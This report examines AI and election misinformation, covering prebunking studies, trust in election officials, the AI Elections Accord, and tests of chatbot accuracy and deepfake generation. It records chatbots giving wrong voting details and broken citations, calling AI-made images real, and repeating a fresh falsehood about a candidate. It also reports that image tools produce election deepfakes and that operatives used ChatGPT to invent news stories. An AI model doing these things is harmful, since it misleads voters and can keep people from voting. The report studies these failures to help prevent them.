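Norden and his co-authors recommend public campaigns to warn voters that someone may try to mislead them. Such warnings could help politicians disown real recordings, and they could also make voters doubt the election office itself.

Carey and colleagues tested part of this objection in a third experiment, with 2,030 Americans in January 2023. Some participants read facts about election security, and others read the same facts after a warning that "politically-motivated groups are using misleading tactics to confuse voters". Both versions made people better at recognising both true and false statements about elections, so neither caused general disbelief. Belief in the false statements fell from 19.5 per cent in the control group to 12.3 per cent with the warning and 10.6 per cent with the facts alone.

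The warning seems to have been a mistake. Among Republicans, belief in false statements fell from 41.3 per cent to 24.4 per cent with the warning, but to 19.7 per cent without it. The version without the warning also improved five of six measures of confidence and beliefs about fraud, while the version with it improved none measurably, though on most measures the difference between the two versions was small enough to be chance. Brian Fogarty, one of the researchers, said in the Lucy Institute's *‘Prebunking’ false election claims may boost trust in elections* that people warned in a polarised environment "can become more skeptical of the message itself".

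Other research is more favourable to warnings. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* cites a meta-analysis in which prebunking that combined warnings with refutations modestly improved people's ability to tell true from false. None of this research settles how official warnings about deepfakes affect voters. An election office would do better to start with the facts, such as how staff check a mail ballot and where to find the official results, and to keep any warning short.

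### Who trusts election officials

Norden's proposal also depends on voters believing what the office tells them. In May 2026, 65 per cent of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the local officials who run their elections, and 54 per cent had that much trust in their secretary of state, according to States United's *Americans Trust State and Local Officials the Most in Running Elections*. At most 10 per cent had no trust at all in local officials, while 46 per cent had none in the Trump administration. These findings support Norden's choice of local offices as the place to check.

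Their support also crosses party lines. Marist Poll's *Election Security, March 2026* reported that 72 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans were confident that their state or local government would run a fair and accurate election. However, the parties had drawn level mainly because Democrats had lost confidence. Democrats' figure had dropped 16 points since October 2024, while Republicans' had risen 3, according to PBS News' *Americans are increasingly worried about voting, new poll shows*.

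UC San Diego's *Trust in elections declines across party lines ahead of 2026 midterms* seems to contradict this, reporting that Republicans' confidence had fallen 17 points by January 2026. But that survey asked about the national count and measured change from just after the 2024 election, when Trump's victory had lifted Republicans' confidence. Pew Research Center's *How confident are Americans in the midterm elections’ fairness and accuracy?* (2026) covers a longer period. Between the summers of 2022 and 2026, confidence that the coming elections would be fair and accurate fell from 81 to 58 per cent among Democrats and rose from 46 to 55 per cent among Republicans.

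Nearly seven in ten adults, including 56 per cent of Republicans, feared that politicians would press election officials to change results, according to a Gallup poll that Semafor reported in *Midterm election fears run high, poll finds* (2026). A voter with this fear may trust her clerk's honesty and still doubt an announcement the clerk makes under pressure.

Van Green (2026) found in *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration* that 81 per cent of people who voted for Republican candidates in the November midterms were confident their own vote was counted accurately. Yet fewer than half of Republicans nationwide considered the elections "free and fair", according to Parks (2026) in *Trump initially accepted the midterm results*. A local official can therefore speak with some authority about her own county, but she may not be able to change a voter's mind about fraud elsewhere.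 The experiments by Carey and colleagues suggest that Republican officials could do so by vouching for a result their party dislikes.

### Lost federal support

The 2024 guide relied heavily on the federal government. Harris and colleagues told offices to take CISA's training, request its security assessments and report many kinds of attack to federal agencies. Norden told Hendrix that much of this support had ended by August 2026. Election officials no longer received the training or free services that CISA used to provide, and the government had stopped supporting the system through which they shared information about threats.

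Norden doubted that new money would quickly repair this. He said many officials would now refuse federal help, partly because the administration had spread lies about elections and partly because the federal staff they knew had been fired or pushed out. Federal funding had already fallen before Trump returned to office. In the four years before the 2024 election, states received about $200 million for election security, a quarter of what Congress had provided in the previous four years.

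States can replace some of the help. Illinois spends about $1.1 million a year on ten cybersecurity experts who support its 102 counties, and Panditharatne and colleagues estimate that similar support nationwide would cost about $34 million. States would also have to replace CISA's Rumor vs. Reality page, which is no longer available. Experiments by Linegar and colleagues suggest AI could help a small office write its own version, but somebody would still have to supply and check the facts.

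Norden asked what should happen when agencies that people used to trust, such as CISA or the Justice Department, publish bad information, and whether chatbots would keep drawing on it. "I don't know the answer to that," he told Hendrix. In September 2026, majorities of Americans already had little or no trust in the federal government's information about elections and politics, according to PBS News' *As midterms approach, new poll finds that few Americans trust campaigns* (2026).

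The problem also weakens the advice to look for a .gov address, since federal agencies use them too. The address proves that a government body published a page, but the page may still be false. Voters can take practical questions to the office responsible, such as asking the county where their polling place is. But if the Justice Department claimed that thousands of non-citizens had voted across the country, a county clerk could answer only for her own county, and voters would have to decide which government website to believe.

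## What Norden asks of technology companies and lawmakers

Even when an election office publishes the right polling hours, voters may get an answer from a search engine or chatbot first. By June 2026, about half of American adults had tried a chatbot and a quarter used one daily, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited by the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop. Norden therefore wants technology companies to direct people to election officials and to let outsiders check whether they keep their promises about elections.

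### The AI Elections Accord

In February 2024, 20 technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, announced the AI Elections Accord at the Munich Security Conference. The number of signatories later reached 27. The companies made eight voluntary pledges, including to assess their models for election risks, to detect and respond to deceptive AI content, and to tell the public what they were doing.

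Soon afterwards, a Brennan Center (2024) analysis called the pledges "entirely unenforceable". In CyberScoop's *AI companies promise to protect our elections*, Norden and David Evan Harris wrote that the accord could make a real difference if companies followed through. But the accord set no benchmarks and required no progress reports, so outsiders could not tell whether a company had kept its word. Half of the companies had made similar promises to the Biden administration the previous summer, and had reported too little since for anyone to judge the results.

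Norden and Harris also found gaps in what the accord covered. It left out AI-generated text, although people had already used chatbots to spread election misinformation. Two signatories, Meta and Stability AI, gave away models that anyone could download and run, so the companies could not see how people used them.

They asked every signatory to publish a monthly report, which would include:

- new policies on AI and elections, and what the company had done to enforce them;
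- the money and full-time staff it devoted to identifying AI-generated material;
- the results of its risk assessments;
- how much AI-generated content it had removed, and how often it had stopped users from creating election content;
- any use of its systems by foreign states or by mercenaries known for interfering in elections;
- the number of moderators and investigators it employed, and the languages they spoke.

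Several of these items measure effort rather than results, since a company could hire many moderators and still miss most fakes. The number of removals is also hard to interpret, because it rises both when a company searches harder and when people post more fakes. Even so, monthly figures would have let outsiders compare companies and notice when one cut its staff before an election.

A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed what the signatories had disclosed. The companies had three chances to report: a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, an update for the accord's website that September, and a request from the Brennan Center in December. Eighty-five per cent gave Warner some information, but fewer than half sent an update to the website, and only 12 answered the Brennan Center. Across all three, companies addressed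 an average of 66.4 per cent of the eight commitments.

The reviewers took the companies at their word, so their ratings measure disclosure better than conduct. The review's appendix, the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), shows how much the ratings depended on the wording of a report. Google received a partial rating on public education for a general statement that it supported media literacy. It received full marks on the same pledge for its reply to Warner, in which it described particular programmes and a €25 million investment. Nearly two-thirds of the failing ratings went to companies that had not submitted a report, some of which may have done useful work without describing it.

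The review proposed that signatories to any future accord pay into a common fund for independent audits, with outside experts supervising. This has not happened with the Munich accord. Norden told Hendrix in August 2026 that the accord's website seemed to have disappeared and that he had seen no recent progress reports. He thought the changed political climate had removed the pressure on many companies to keep their commitments.

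### What chatbots tell voters

Starting in February, Norden and six co-authors tested the companies' products for *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?*, a Brennan Center brief published in August 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) explains that the team drew on the biographies and social media posts of people who deny election results. They put the false claims they found there to six chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, and kept pressing when the chatbots disagreed.

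Every chatbot disputed every conspiracy theory. This surprised Norden, who had worried that they would endorse the theories because chatbots tend to agree with their users. They often praised the user's patriotism or sympathised with the suspicion, then gave facts that contradicted it. Norden thinks this approach persuades suspicious people better than telling them they are foolish.

The details were less reliable. Half of all responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. A third had a factual error, and a third had broken links or misleading citations, many of them to federal pages that the administration had taken down. Claude, for example, correctly explained why bribing one election worker could not rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. A suspicious voter who caught the mistake might dismiss the rest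 of the answer.

The AI tools in the study also produced convincing fake images, video and audio about elections. When the researchers showed the chatbots AI-generated images and asked whether the images were real, most chatbots answered wrongly, even about images they had made themselves. Some linked a fake to a real event or credited it to a real photographer. A voter who asked a chatbot to check a suspicious picture could end up more convinced that it was real.

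The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, asked more practical questions. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) collected 2,400 responses from six models in June 2026. They wrote 20 questions for each of ten states and asked each model every question in both English and Spanish. Of each state's 20 questions, 15 were ones an ordinary voter might ask, such as how to register or vote by mail, and five contained a misleading claim.

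The ISD results match Norden's on conspiracy theories. No model endorsed the misleading claims in English more than 4 per cent of the time. But 29 per cent of answers to the ordinary questions in English were incomplete, outdated or wrong. Most of these got the main point right but omitted something a voter needed, such as a deadline. Another 12 per cent of all answers were outdated or inaccurate. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

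OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89 per cent of its English answers accurate and complete, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash followed with 84 per cent. The other four models, from Meta, DeepSeek, Anthropic and xAI, scored between 61 and 66 per cent. All six did worse in Spanish, with 55 per cent of answers accurate and complete overall, compared with 71 per cent in English.

These figures probably overstate how often an average voter would encounter errors, because de la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes and lawsuits. They also asked each question only once, and reached five of the models through developer interfaces, which may lack the safeguards in companies' public apps. But Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that a separate study by Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36 per cent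 of chatbots' answers about elections, close to the Brennan Center's one in three.

An error in a practical detail, such as a deadline, does more damage than a slightly wrong account of how ballots are counted, because it may keep someone from voting.

Chatbots have more trouble with false stories that nobody has yet debunked. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a Russia-linked video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reported that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the falsehoods. Norden had hoped chatbots would cope with new rumours because most rumours repeat old themes, but an invented scandal about one candidate has no such history.

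### Sending voters to official information

Norden would like chatbots to show "a little humility" about voting questions and tell people where to find the answer. Companies can do this by having the chatbot link to voting information from the office responsible for it. In January 2024, OpenAI said it was working with the National Association of Secretaries of State to direct people who asked about voting procedures to CanIVote.org.

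A company can also obtain current data and let the chatbot answer directly. The United States has more than 10,000 election jurisdictions, and Democracy Works' *Democracy's AI-Fueled Information Challenge* (2026) warns that an AI system without reliable data can confidently misstate their rules. Democracy Works is a nonprofit that supplies voting information to technology services. Before the midterms, it partnered with MapQuest so that people could find their polling place and get directions in one app. Norden believed, but was not certain, that Anthropic also had a partnership with Democracy Works.

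A link takes voters to a page that officials can correct at once, but voters have to click it. Direct answers are more convenient, but if the company's data is out of date, every voter who asks gets the same wrong answer.

*AI and Elections* (States United Democracy Center, 2026) draws on 899 responses collected from ChatGPT and Google AI between September 2025 and February 2026. It found that the two services directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time, though they improved over the period.

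Citing an official page doesn't guarantee a correct answer. De la Fuente and colleagues found that the models cited mostly government sources for ordinary voting questions, but the mix of sources had no clear relationship with accuracy. They advised election officials to keep their pages up to date and make sure AI companies' web search software can read them.

This means more work for election offices that are already short of staff and federal help. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes research by Isabel Linzer and Lia Merivaki that called for closer coordination between election officials, AI companies and civil society, and for more money and expertise for officials. Norden said no AI company had consulted the Brennan Center before the August study. He and his colleagues contacted the major companies the day it came out, and all were willing to talk.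 He added that some companies were training election officials, but far less than they should.

Before the midterms, OpenAI also stopped Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 fabricated news stories for outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets had already published the stories. The company made ChatGPT more cautious about images, too. When the Brennan Center repeated its image tests in October, ChatGPT consistently produced cartoons when prompted about election fraud. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) describes this as the only real safety improvement among the six image generators. Google's Gemini, by contrast, had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images.

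Ahmed wants companies to treat election content as a sensitive category and apply the same safeguards in every version of a chatbot. OpenAI's change suggests a company can do this within months.

### Watermarks and provenance data

To help software recognize AI-generated media, companies can attach provenance data to the file or embed a watermark, a signal in the image or sound itself. Norden and Harris noted in 2024 that people could remove the most widely adopted form of provenance data in seconds. They had more hope for SynthID, a Google watermark designed to resist removal, and wanted Google to share the technology with the accord's other signatories.

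California has since made some marking compulsory. Its AI Transparency Act took effect in August 2026 and applies to generative AI systems with more than 1 million monthly users or visitors, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. Providers must include provenance data in AI-generated images, video and audio, and offer the public a free detection tool. The requirements do not cover text, and Norden and Harris had criticised the accord for the same omission. State lawmakers were already considering changes to several of the requirements when the law took effect.

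Compliance was patchy at first. The news site Indicator examined 13 companies for *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, and Compliance Week, citing that investigation, reported that several platforms still lacked a detection tool.

Norden sees another weakness in the law, which does not require one company's tool to detect another's marks. A voter with a suspicious picture may not know which company's AI made it, so she might have to try several detectors. He would like a common standard, or a tool that works across companies.

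Chatbots could check images for people, but Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, found that most did not look for the labels. Norden told Hendrix that Gemini was the exception among the chatbots his team tested after the law took effect. It read the provenance data, identified AI images more accurately than before, and told users that the data was only one piece of evidence. That caution was sensible because an image without a label may be genuine, or someone may have removed the label or used a tool that never added one.

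Another part of the California law might help when a politician calls a genuine recording fake. From 2028, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* requires makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders to let users embed information about the device in what they record. Someone who filmed a politician taking a bribe could then offer evidence that the video came from a camera. But if the feature was off, the politician could cite the missing data as a reason to doubt the video.

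### Labels, bans and free speech

In their 2025 agenda, Norden, Panditharatne and colleagues call on Congress and the states to require clear labels on deepfakes and other manipulated media in political communications. The rule would apply to candidates, parties and other political groups, and only when the change would give a reasonable viewer or listener a significantly different understanding of what happened. A campaign could brighten a photograph without a label, but would need one if it made an opponent seem to say something he had never said.

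They would separately require AI developers, social media platforms and search engines to publish information about the volume of political deepfakes and their use of watermarks and provenance data. This would make part of the monthly report that Norden and Harris requested in 2024 a legal requirement. Major platforms would also have to detect and label some political deepfakes that campaigns had not disclosed.

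The agenda proposes a ban on knowingly and intentionally spreading deepfakes with "strong potential to suppress votes" in the 60 days before an election. Examples include a fake video of an inaccessible polling place or of election officials turning voters away. Someone who shared such a video believing it was real would not break the law.

The ban is narrow enough to miss some of the fakes Norden fears. It would not cover a fake video of workers destroying ballots released the day after the election, because the video would fall outside the 60 days and could no longer suppress a vote, though it could still damage confidence in the result. Foreign forgers would be hard to prosecute. Since a court would usually rule after the election, the law would have to work mainly by deterring people.

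R Street, a free-market think tank, argued in October 2024 that lawmakers should not regulate this kind of speech. It wanted them to support election officials, who can correct false claims about voting and explain the safeguards in advance. It would leave campaigns and their supporters to correct fakes about candidates, because the First Amendment generally protects political speech.

R Street argued that most state laws on AI-generated election misinformation addressed the wrong problem. Almost all protected candidates but did not cover fakes about the voting process, which worried R Street more. By its count, 20 states had such laws, and 15 of the laws dated from 2024. Most required labels, while California, Minnesota and Texas had bans. A federal judge had put on hold one California law that covered fakes about both candidates and voting, over concerns that it violated the First Amendment.

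Norden's proposed ban is easier to defend than a general ban on political deepfakes. It concerns facts about whether and how people can vote, and several states already forbid deliberate lies about them. A fake that keeps a voter at home also does harm that a later correction cannot undo. R Street's objection is stronger against broad labelling rules, which could discourage satire or lead to disputes over how much editing changes a video's meaning. Anonymous forgers, who have the most reason to deceive, are also unlikely to comply with such rules.

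Congress has shown little interest in either proposal. As of mid-2026, neither chamber had considered legislation on AI-generated images except in connection with sexual abuse, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag*. R Street's alternative also depends on lawmakers, because county clerks need staff, training and a working website to answer false claims quickly.
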